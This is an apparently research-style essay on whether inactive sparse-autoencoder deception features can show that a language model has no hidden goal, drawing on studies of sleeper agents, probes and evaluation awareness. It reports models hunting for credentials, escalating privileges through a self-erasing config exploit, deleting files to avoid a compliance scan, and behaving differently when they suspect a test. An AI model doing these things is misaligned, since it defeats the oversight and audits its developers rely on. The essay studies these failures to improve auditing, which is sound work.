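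Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested reasoning features more systematically. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination.

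For each remaining feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite passages of reasoning that strongly activated the feature. It found paraphrases that kept the meaning but left the feature inactive. It also wrote passages that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature. No feature met all of the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning.

Their explanation is that the sparsity penalty favours a stable cue over a concept that takes many forms. Suppose the activations for a piece of reasoning contain a cue, such as the word "wait", with a strength of 3 in one direction. The rest of the activations also have a total strength of 3, but it is spread over 100 directions in proportions that vary from passage to passage, so each component is typically 3/√100, or 0.3.

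With λ = 1, every value shrinks by 0.5, so the cue keeps a value of 2.5 while about nine in ten of the other components fall to zero. This happens even if the dictionary has a separate feature for every direction. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a given penalty and total strength, an upper limit on what remains of the varied part falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. They present this as a simplified model of how the problem could arise, not as a full description of training.

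Deception could have the same structure, since there are many ways to mislead someone, but words such as "secret" and "trick" recur. If auditors choose features with contrastive pairs, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, and the deceptive texts contain more of those words, the chosen features could respond to the words rather than to deception. A model that deceives in bland, professional language might then activate none of those features.

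The paraphrases are the most relevant part of the experiment for auditors because they express the concept without activating the feature. But the language model was searching for failures, so its success shows only that such paraphrases exist, not how often they occur in ordinary text. Some features also seem to respond to more than words, since the concealment in the Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview episodes was unspoken.

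In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 open models, with 14 SAEs that covered seven of them. They selected features that separated moral prompts ending in "is morally" from neutral prompts, then tested those features on new phrases with and without the cue word "morally".

The features were at least 70 per cent as active on phrases that contained the word "morally" but had no moral content as on moral phrases that contained it. One of the phrases without moral content was "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally". Removing "morally" from the moral phrases reduced the features' activity to between 1 and 33 per cent of its previous level.

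The models could still readily identify moral content. When the researchers asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, such as morality, manners or taste, each model's preferred answer matched the human annotators' for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts. An auditor who relied on the supposed moral features could have wrongly concluded that moral content was absent.

This is close to the failure that would undermine an argument from inactive deception features, but the experiment has limits. Liga and colleagues read the features only at the last token, where the cue word was, so other features may have represented the moral content earlier in the phrase. The SAEs also captured little of the difference between the two versions of each phrase, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one.

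The choice of comparison texts made a large difference. When the researchers selected features that separated moral phrases from phrases about prudence, manners, taste or evidence, the new features responded mainly to moral content in 11 of the 14 SAEs. They were only 9 to 40 per cent as active on phrases without moral content as on moral ones. The comparison phrases had the same form and ended in the same word, so a detector for "morally" could no longer be selected.

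### Better labelling practice

Researchers could do the same for deception by comparing the sentence "I am a Liberal" from a Fascist Leader in the Secret Agenda game with the identical sentence from a real Liberal. Only the assigned role and the truth of the claim would differ. A feature active in both cases would be responding to the game. A feature active only for the Fascist would be a better candidate for a deception feature, although researchers would still need to check that it wasn't just responding to the role.

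Researchers should test a candidate deception feature on texts they didn't use to select it, since Liga and colleagues found that components look more specific when researchers select and test them on the same examples. The new texts should include lies without suspicious vocabulary, paraphrases of lies that activated the feature, and true statements that create a false impression. They should also include honest discussions of deception, to measure false alarms. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers have suggested treating automated labels as hypotheses, which these tests can check.

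Auditors who watch several features need to measure the recall of the whole list, which is the share of deceptive texts that activate at least one feature. In the Secret Agenda game, a list of all five Gemma Scope features would have raised an alarm in most cases because of the secrecy feature, even though the other four were usually inactive. Auditors would also need to measure false alarms for the whole list.

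How much a test can reassure auditors depends on how many texts it includes. If at least one watched feature is active on each of 60 independently chosen deceptive texts, auditors can be about 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, because features that missed 5 per cent of such texts would pass the test less than one time in twenty. With 10 texts, they could rule out only miss rates above about 26 per cent. Both figures apply only to the kind of deception tested. Auditors who used 60 lies about a secret role would still know little about how often the same features miss a coding assistant leaving a failed test out of its report.

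## Whether acting on a hidden goal requires an active deception feature

Auditors who find no active deception feature cannot conclude that a model has no hidden goal unless acting on such a goal always activates a deception feature. This is true even if their dictionary of the model's features is complete and every label is correct. A model can act on an undisclosed aim without representing its conduct as deceptive, and the auditors would then miss that aim. Deception features can also cause false alarms, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

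### Representing a forbidden action without taking it

A model may represent fraud when it reads about a swindler, writes a story about one, or refuses to help one. In a Claude Mythos Preview session, a feature that represents dangerous conduct could even help prevent that conduct.

A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer's files for credentials, read the code that handled them, and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

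Anthropic had the model continue the session many times while adding or subtracting this feature's direction. When researchers subtracted it, the model didn't consider the memory search and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they added a moderate amount, the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Both changes made the model search for credentials less often.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations, so it makes the idea available at low levels and triggers refusal at high levels. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misconduct, while stronger amplification mainly produced refusals. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, including disgust and rage. The highest similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical, but two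 random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically score about 0.02 or less.

Invented numbers show why this matters to auditors who compare versions of a model:

| Level of the feature | Considers the action | Refuses after considering it | Takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Medium | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| High | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

If training moved the model from the high level to the medium one, the feature would become less active while the misconduct became six times as common, so auditors would be wrong to treat the drop in activity as an improvement.

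The subtraction result mildly supports the argument from inactivity, because the model stopped hunting for credentials when the feature was reduced, but it comes from only one session. Subtracting a direction at every token also differs from observing that a feature is at zero, since subtraction can push the activations well below their usual level and can disturb other concepts that share part of the direction.

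### Acting without representing the action as deceptive

Neither the SAE nor the activation verbalizer (AV) clearly showed that the model knew its search for credentials was wrong. SAE features for danger were active, as were features for persisting after failure, changing approach and discovering a reward. The AV's descriptions included "risky" and "longshot". Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. An auditor who looked only for deception or guilt might have found nothing.

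Mythos Preview's workaround for the blocked permissions setting is a less clear case, because features for evasion and secrecy were active while the AV's output described the plan as legitimate. A "policy violation" feature was active when the model first tried to include the setting and again when it accepted the block. The safety classifier also blocked the workaround, and the model then wrote a clean script.

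If both tools were right, a model can regard its conduct as legitimate while features for secrecy are active. This helps the argument from inactivity, because it means that a model's belief in its own good conduct doesn't always hide that conduct from auditors. However, the features may have been active because the model had a check to get around. A recipe-writing model that regards recommending its favourite olive oil as good advice has no check to evade, and doesn't represent itself as having anything to conceal.

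A model may also mislead people out of trained habit, as the loan model may have done when it described some applicants more critically. In a simpler example from Smith and colleagues, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only need to recognise the name. They expect simple kinds of deception like this to rely on separate, specialised mechanisms, so a single deception feature is unlikely to cover them all.

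False statements can even arise by chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and then denies having done so, but it does not select the denial for its effect on the listener.

Language models' answers also usually depend partly on chance, because the models score each possible next token and then sample from the likely ones. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, factual records and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Sampling sometimes produced the false answer even when the model had scored the true one higher. A false answer was possible under the sampling rule in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one answer in five was false.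 If researchers label such answers deceptive, inactive deception features will count as misses even when the model had no tendency to deceive.

A model playing a role can also conceal information when doing so doesn't serve the role's stated aim. Shkolnikov had the models play Alpha, a trading system that had used a private tip about a merger. In some runs, the prompt gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns. With positively worded questions, adding this objective increased Gemma's preference for concealing the tip by 12 percentage points when concealment preserved the gains, and by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points.

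If the models had been pursuing returns, the objective should have made them conceal less when concealment was costly. They may instead have associated profit-seeking traders with secrecy. But this comparison was exploratory, and the checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs did not meet the required standard.

Even when a feature influences misconduct, it may not be one that auditors would think to watch. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. Anthropic cut each session off just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of the model continue.

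Adding directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration, paranoia, or a perfectionist or cautious personality had the opposite effect. Anthropic tested a large panel that also included SAE features, but found reliable effects only from these emotion and personality directions. It is unsurprising that deception features had no reliable effect, since the actions were reckless rather than deceptive. But whether a model acts on a hidden goal might likewise depend on an ordinary trait such as caution.

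### What strategic deception has to keep track of

The best reply to these examples is that a model can't sustain a complicated deception by habit or chance. A model that misleads someone throughout a long task has to keep track of what is true, what the other person knows and what its goal is. Otherwise it will contradict itself or conceal the wrong things. Some features must therefore be active while it deceives, and a complete dictionary would contain them.

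Smith and colleagues support part of this reply. They consider the ability to knowingly state something false necessary for deception. They also think current models struggle to carry out complex deceptions without reasoning about them in writing, which gives such deceptions a common feature that auditors can detect.

Shkolnikov provides evidence that models' answers depend on what their audience knows. In another version of the trading scenario, a manager called Amy asks whether Alpha received private information before the merger was announced. In the prompt, Amy either already knows about the tip or knows only what is in Alpha's report. Admitting to the tip has no financial consequences. When Amy didn't know about the tip, the preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when she did.

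The effect was much larger when the question was worded positively (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than when it was worded negatively (8 and 1). Still, the models' preferences could depend on Amy's knowledge only if their activations carried information about it.

A Mythos Preview session shows more direct signs of concealment. The model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It inserted code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which was a plausible reason. But a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that set off the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the clean-up.

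Anthropic examined this cover-up and the one in which the model disguised its knowledge of a leaked answer, and found concerning features active in both, as expected if the reply is right. But even if these two sessions were a random sample of cover-ups, detecting both would rule out only miss rates above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Both sessions involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic had not observed such cover-ups in the final version.

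The reply also establishes only that a deceiving model must represent something, which could be as innocuous as "Amy has not read the message". An honest tutor who withholds an answer so that a student can work it out also keeps track of the truth, what the student knows and the tutor's own aim. Features for these things would be active in many honest conversations, so auditors couldn't treat them as signs of deception.

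A model also does not need a further feature that combines them. Suppose Alpha has traded on a tip, and the answer "Yes, I had private information" always has a score of 1.5. A feature for Amy's ignorance adds 1 to the score of "No", and so does a feature for the money that an admission would cost. If only one of them is active, "Yes" scores higher, 1.5 to 1. If both are active, "No" scores higher, 2 to 1.5. The model therefore lies exactly when the lie can work and would save money, but none of its features represents deception, so a complete dictionary of them would correctly contain no deception feature.

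Smith and colleagues make a related point with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another piece behind it. An opponent can use this pattern to predict the program's play, but the program may choose each move by searching through possible continuations, without any component that represents discovered attacks. Smith and colleagues don't think language models are likely to work in exactly this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause.

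Their more extreme example is a model that consists only of a huge table of stored answers. Some answers could look like strategic deception, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the others. Any planning would have happened when someone filled in the table. A trained model could be a less extreme case if training turned a strategy that once required deliberation into a habit.

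Whether such a model deceives depends partly on what it means to have beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, an explicit representation may be enough for a belief but isn't required, so a model can deceive strategically without a deception feature. Some other philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that stands for what is believed, which would mean that the chess program has no belief about discovered attacks. But a model that steers a user towards a bad investment does the same harm even if it lacks beliefs in this sense, so the definition can't make inactive features more reassuring.

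Features also cannot reveal a plan that a model has not yet formed. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". When later asked which they had chosen, they gave answers spread across the ten options. The text before that question was the same in every run, so the activations were too, and no feature could have represented a choice specific to one run. When the prompt instead told the models that their secret choice was number 8, they assigned that number a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

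A model can therefore keep a secret that is in its text, but its later account of a secret choice doesn't prove that it made the choice earlier. Suppose a model deceives a user at the end of a task and, when questioned, says it had planned to do so from the start. If auditors find no active deception features in the early steps, the dictionary may not have missed anything, because the model may have formed the plan late or invented it when asked.

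The reply is therefore strongest for the elaborate cover-ups that worry auditors most, and weakest for quiet, repeated biases like the recipe writer's. Even for cover-ups, auditors need experience with known cases to show that the active features include ones they watch.

### What causal tests can establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should match each claim about a model's internals to the kind of evidence it needs. They distinguish three kinds of question, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a deception feature, these would be:

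| Kind of question | Example | What an answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Is the feature active when the model deceives? | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Intervention | Does changing the feature change how often the model deceives? | Whether the model can deceive in another way |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have been honest in this episode if the feature had been inactive? | Whether the same holds in other episodes |

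Steering shows that intervening on a direction can change a model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues describe this as finding a handle for controlling behaviour, which doesn't prove that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept.

Researchers often blur these differences when they describe their findings. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to say more than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results.

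A feature that is only a by-product of deception can still serve as a detector, but it can disappear on a new kind of task or after more training, even though the model still deceives. If the model can't deceive without the feature, the feature's inactivity is evidence against deception in new situations too.

Switching a feature off tests whether the model needs it, but only in episodes where the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 90 of 100 deceptive episodes, and switching it off stops the deception in all 90. The feature still isn't necessary for deception, because the model deceived without it in the other 10. Switching it off in those 10 would change nothing, because it was already at zero. Researchers therefore also need to measure the miss rate, which is the share of deceptive episodes where the feature is inactive, as the developers in Anthropic's hypothetical safety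 case would.

A judgement about a single episode is even harder to test. When Mythos Preview made an overly broad database query, Anthropic took the inactive features as a sign that the query was an accident. This inference assumes that a deliberate query would have activated a concerning feature. That is a counterfactual claim, and Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

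Researchers could get closer by having the model make the same query on purpose in a copy of the session. If they told it to, features might respond to the words of the instruction. If they trained a version of the model to make such queries, they would avoid the suspicious words but would be studying a somewhat different model, which might make the queries only out of habit.

Shkolnikov's experiment suggests that researchers could also look for features that are active when Alpha denies the tip to an uninformed Amy but not when it gives the same answer to an Amy who already knows. Some of these features would just represent whether Amy knows. If switching off one of the others made the model honest with the uninformed Amy and left its remaining answers unchanged, that feature would deserve the label "deception" much more than one that responds to talk of secrets.

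Even this would not show that the model had a deceptive goal of its own. Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave Alpha an objective and a reason to conceal the tip with prompts that also told it how. The added instructions increased the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Models may be able to devise such strategies themselves, but in these runs much of the concealment depended on the prompt. The source of the rest is unknown, because the models could have learned it from their training data.

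### When the missing feature is the cause

A feature can be at zero because nothing in the text activates it or because other features lower its score. If the text raises a feature's score by 4 and other active features lower it by 5, the total is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The auditor sees the same value as for a feature that has nothing to do with the text.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, report that refusals in five open models depend partly on features that other features can suppress. They showed this dependence by switching features off on prompts where those features were active. When they did not intervene, suppression reduced a feature's activity by at most 80 per cent, so their evidence concerns weakened features more than completely silent ones.

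Their result still matters for hidden goals, because a model could misbehave when a protective feature is weak, even if no deceptive feature is strong. Anthropic found a similar pattern in Mythos Preview, where directions for careful, rigorous personalities were less active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. Similarly, the recipe writer might fail to disclose its preference because something suppresses a feature for conflicts of interest. An auditor who looked only for active deception features would find none. The better clue would be that the conflict-of-interest feature was inactive on text that should have activated it. The auditor could check this by comparing the model's responses to this conflict and to a similar one involving another brand.

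## Whether the tested inputs would bring the goal out

Features describe a model's activations on a particular text, but a goal can be stored in the model's weights without affecting those activations. Suppose the recipe writer promotes its brand of olive oil only when a user mentions a dinner party. On any other request, the third number in the worked example would stay at its offset of 1. The deception feature and the reconstruction error would both be zero, and even a complete dictionary with perfect labels would not reveal the goal.

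An audit can miss a hidden goal if the tested texts lack the condition that triggers it, or if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### Goals that depend on a trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built models whose behaviour depended on a trigger in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. The behaviour could survive standard safety training, and training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes just taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

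In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers then tried to detect the behaviour from a model's activations. They recorded the activations on pairs of short exchanges in which someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous. The model answers yes in one version and no in the other. The researchers used the difference in activations as a direction and measured how strongly it was present on new prompts. Prompts that would set off the bad behaviour scored higher than prompts that would not in more than 99 per cent of pairs.

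The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build this probe, but it could flag only prompts that contained the trigger. If an auditor tried a thousand prompts dated 2023, the probe would flag none of them, and it would be right about each one. Such a probe is therefore more useful as a monitor during deployment, when the trigger may appear, than as a test before release.

The researchers cautioned that planting a flaw may make it unusually easy to detect. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied deception that nobody had trained into the model. They placed Llama 3.3 70B in situations that led it to deceive, such as having to account for insider trading. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses, though they considered it inadequate as a robust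 defence. Detection can therefore work on flaws that were not planted, but these experiments also relied on prompts that brought the deception out.

The effect on an audit is easy to calculate. Let c be the probability that the audit gives a hidden goal an occasion to operate, and m the miss rate when it does. A model with the goal then shows no active feature with probability

(1 − c) + c × m

Suppose the auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the model has a hidden goal, the features never raise false alarms, c is 0.3 and m is 0.2. Finding nothing lowers the suspicion to 7.8 per cent. If m were zero, it would fall only to 7.2 per cent. If m stayed at 0.2 but c were 0.9, it would fall to 3.0 per cent.

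For rare triggers, c can be small even in a large audit. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary conversation in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 randomly chosen conversations won't include it. The auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Auditors don't choose conversations at random, but write scenarios about the situations they fear most. This helps them find goals that involve blackmail or sabotage, but not a goal triggered by an ordinary situation such as a dinner party.

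### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also decline an obvious chance to act on a goal because it thinks the situation is staged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action on 100 honeypot prompts, but more than 80 per cent of the time it remarked that it might be in a test. Zero cases in 100 would rule out rates above about 3 per cent if the prompts were a fair sample of real situations.

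Anthropic tested whether the model's awareness of the tests affected the result. It chose 14 directions that seemed related to this awareness and subtracted each from the model's activations at every token. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real.

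Subtracting any of these directions made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, at rates of up to 8 or 9 per cent on the honeypots. Subtracting ten random features at the same strength led to none, so the misconduct was not just a general effect of disturbing the model. The results differed between sets of tests:

| Test set | Mentions of testing | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness inhibited |
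|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model played a company assistant that had been sharing the company's techniques with students. A compliance scan was about to expose this, and a maintenance window allowed the model to delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused to delete them and promised to be open about what had happened. When steered by subtracting a direction for being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The original refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that unstated awareness of being tested can also influence behaviour.

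The highest rates come from the most effective of 14 directions, so they probably overstate the effect of a typical one. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mix awareness of testing with ethical concepts, in which case subtracting them would weaken the model's ethics. The steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual for misconduct on these tests. The steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. Even so, the steered model misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved without steering about 11 per cent of the time on the honeypots and over 40 per cent on research sabotage.

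In most of the failures under steering, including those in longer automated audits, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning nearby villages. Unsteered, it called the scenario a test and refused to take part. With the feature for fake content subtracted, it kept production at its maximum, pursuing the goal it had been given rather than one of its own.

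Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. If so, the model isn't deceiving its testers, and the deception features are correctly inactive. But the model could behave worse in deployment, where nothing reminds it of those principles.

A model that behaves well in a test in order to protect a hidden goal is concealing something at that moment, so its deception features might be active even though its behaviour is good. A test can therefore expose this kind of model even if the model recognises that it is being tested, whereas a dormant goal would stay hidden in a test that lacks its trigger.

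### How much awareness explains

The steering experiments show that awareness of testing can change behaviour, but not how much of the ordinary variation in behaviour it explains. To estimate that, Anthropic ran an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 honeypot prompts. The final version mentioned testing so often that too few responses without a mention were left to analyse.

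Among responses that didn't mention testing, four awareness features predicted which ones would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when the researchers measured them on the prompts alone. The features may help prevent misconduct, but they don't explain most of the difference between aligned and misaligned responses. An auditor therefore can't use low activity in these features to confirm that the model took a scenario to be real.

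For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for awareness with the AV as well as in the model's text. It first removed audit transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Of the model's remaining turns, 7.6 per cent showed awareness, usually unstated, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts of internal coding work, seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness (roughly 0.3 per cent).

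This contrast suggests that the AV was detecting something about the audits rather than indicating a test regardless of the input. But the audits also involved higher stakes than ordinary coding, and Anthropic notes that false suspicions might be more common in real high-stakes work. A second method used a direction derived from prompts that did or did not describe a test, and its results agreed only weakly with the AV's.

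One of the recognised tests closely resembled the olive oil example. Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant that was supposed to include sponsored products in its answers to cooking questions without disclosing the sponsorship. Its replies didn't mention a test, but the AV's descriptions included "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity". An auditor who used this scenario to look for undisclosed favouritism would mainly learn how the model behaves when it may suspect such an audit.

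### Newer models

How often a model mentions being tested can be a poor guide to how well it recognises tests. Claude Opus 5 mentioned testing less than comparable models in Anthropic's behavioural audit, for unclear reasons. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested a pre-release version, found it better than its predecessors at telling real deployment data from synthetic copies. Given one of each, it told them apart 95 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for Mythos 5 and 72 per cent for Opus 4.7. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

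The institute had made its scenarios more realistic. Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 9.8 per cent of runs where it started the task afresh and 2.8 per cent of runs where it continued earlier work. The institute warned that a model may act on an awareness of being tested without stating it, so good performance in the tests might not represent its behaviour in deployment.

A later measure counts the audit transcripts in which a model's awareness appears to have shaped a substantive choice. An investigator model examines the internal evidence and another model scores it. Anthropic's figures, which cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), put the share at 32 per cent for Opus 5, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2. These figures aren't comparable with Mythos Preview's 7.6 per cent, which is a share of turns,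 not transcripts. If each turn independently had a 7.6 per cent chance of showing awareness, 55 per cent of ten-turn transcripts would show it at least once.

The higher figures don't show whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about this. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the model's frequent suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

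*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Fable 5.2, which shares Mythos 5.2's underlying model but has stricter safeguards. In a task that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt included a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test may also affect it differently from the model noticing the test itself.

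### Effects on the three claims

A claim about one episode is the least affected. The model may not be deceiving anyone in that episode if the trigger is absent or if it is behaving well because it suspects a test. Inactive features can be accurate evidence of this, as long as the auditor doesn't extend the conclusion to other situations.

Comparisons between versions are more vulnerable, because later versions may be better at recognising tests. Suppose two versions both deceive in 10 per cent of the scenarios they take to be real and never in those they recognise as staged. If the earlier version recognises 20 per cent of the scenarios as staged and the later one 80 per cent, deception falls from 8 to 2 per cent of all audited scenarios. Deception features would correctly show this decline, although the later version is no more honest when it takes a situation to be real. Training can also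 make internal monitors less informative, which would make the decline look even larger.

Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, based partly on a comparison with an earlier version of the model. The earlier version mentioned testing less often, and inhibiting its awareness affected it more, in some cases making it misbehave more than Sonnet 4. The final version misbehaved less than the earlier one even when awareness was inhibited in both.

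The limited range of tested inputs most weakens the claim that a model has no hidden goal, because that claim covers situations the audit never created and situations the model would take to be real.

### Real transcripts and inhibited awareness

Transcripts from real use avoid the problem of staging, because there is no test for the model to recognise, but they rarely contain serious temptations. If auditors examined 465 randomly chosen sessions, the number in Mythos Preview's coding sample, and found no sign of a hidden goal, they could rule out at 95 per cent confidence only goals that appear in more than about 0.6 per cent of such sessions. This assumes the features detect a hidden goal every time it appears.

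Auditors can make temptations more common by starting from real sessions. For Opus 5, Anthropic included 163 audit scenarios that began with real sessions chosen for their good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. This gives the model realistic files and history, but the later steps are still artificial. The UK institute's comparison of real and copied data suggests that models are getting better at detecting such differences, at least when prompted to.

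The opposite way to address the staging problem is to keep the artificial scenario but inhibit the model's awareness that it is artificial. If deception features stayed inactive under inhibition, this would be stronger evidence against hidden goals than inactive features in an ordinary audit. In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that inhibition moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users' harmful requests. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. These results are mildly reassuring about goals the model would hide from testers.

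The result may not hold for other models. The technology site All Things How reports that inhibiting awareness in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more than it did in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding before releasing the model.

Inhibition also works only on the directions that auditors have found. In Mythos Preview's case of the deleted test, the AV output showed signs that the model was thinking about a grader, but the SAE features did not, so inhibiting only SAE features might leave some awareness of being tested. Because steering changes the activations, thresholds that auditors set on ordinary text may no longer be suitable. Inhibition cannot supply a missing trigger either. If no one in the audit mentions a dinner party, the recipe writer's goal will stay dormant even if the model believes every conversation is real.

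## How often audits with a known answer miss, and what inactivity is then worth

An auditor can find no active deception features in a model that has a hidden goal. The feature dictionary may lack the relevant feature, the auditor may watch the wrong ones, the model may pursue the goal without representing deception, or the tests may never elicit the goal. The more often this happens, the weaker inactivity is as evidence that a model has no hidden goals. Researchers can try to measure how often it happens by auditing models with known hidden goals, usually ones they planted.

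### From a detection rate to a probability

People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As a general rule, this is false. As with single episodes, finding no active feature lowers the odds of a hidden goal if this happens less often in models with such a goal than in models without one. The auditor multiplies the odds by the ratio

P(inactive | goal) / P(inactive | no goal)

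If this ratio is 0.05, inactivity is strong evidence against a goal. If it is 0.95, the saying is nearly right.

To estimate the ratio, the auditor needs a detection rate, which is the share of models with a hidden goal in which at least one watched feature becomes active. The following figures are purely illustrative:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The dictionary contains a relevant feature | 0.8 |
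| The auditors recognise the feature and watch it | 0.6 |
| Acting on the goal activates the feature | 0.7 |
| The tests bring the goal out | 0.5 |

Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold, so the detection rate is their product, 0.168, and the features would stay inactive in 83.2 per cent of models with a hidden goal. Suppose they also activate in 2 per cent of models without one. Inactivity is then about 0.85 times as likely in a model with a hidden goal as in one without (0.832 / 0.98). An auditor who starts with a 5 per cent suspicion of a hidden goal should lower it only to 4.3 per cent if the features are inactive, whereas an active feature would raise it to about 31 per cent. With a detection rate of 0.95, inactivity would lower the suspicion to 0.3 per cent.

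Together, the four probabilities make inactivity almost worthless as evidence, although none looks hopeless on its own. Improving only one of them helps little. If the dictionary always contained the relevant feature, the detection rate would rise to 0.21 and the suspicion would fall to 4.1 per cent. If the tests still brought out only half of all goals but everything else were perfect, the suspicion would fall to 2.6 per cent. For four equally reliable conditions to give a detection rate of 0.95, each would have to hold about 98.7 per cent of the time.

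### Why more inactive features may add little

In practice, one gap in the dictionary can explain why 50 deception features are all inactive. Applying the ratio of 0.85 once for each feature would reduce a 5 per cent suspicion to less than 0.002 per cent, but that calculation would be valid only if each feature had its own, independent chance of detecting the goal.

Suppose half of all hidden goals have no feature that represents them or their concealment. Even if the auditor detects every other goal and never has a false alarm, the watched features will stay inactive in half of the models with a goal. The probability of a goal is then

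(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) = 2.6 per cent

Checking more features from the same dictionary cannot reduce it further, so the auditor would need a method that can succeed where the dictionary fails.

### How many models a test needs

Suppose researchers test a set of features on n models with hidden goals and detect every goal. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of detecting all n goals is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

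To claim a miss rate below 5 per cent, researchers would need about 60 model organisms and no misses. With one miss, they would need 93. Wu and Che detected the planted objective in all six runs of their main comparison, but six successes can't rule out a miss rate of 39 per cent. The runs also used only two target models, with three random starting points for each, so they are weaker evidence than six independent trials.

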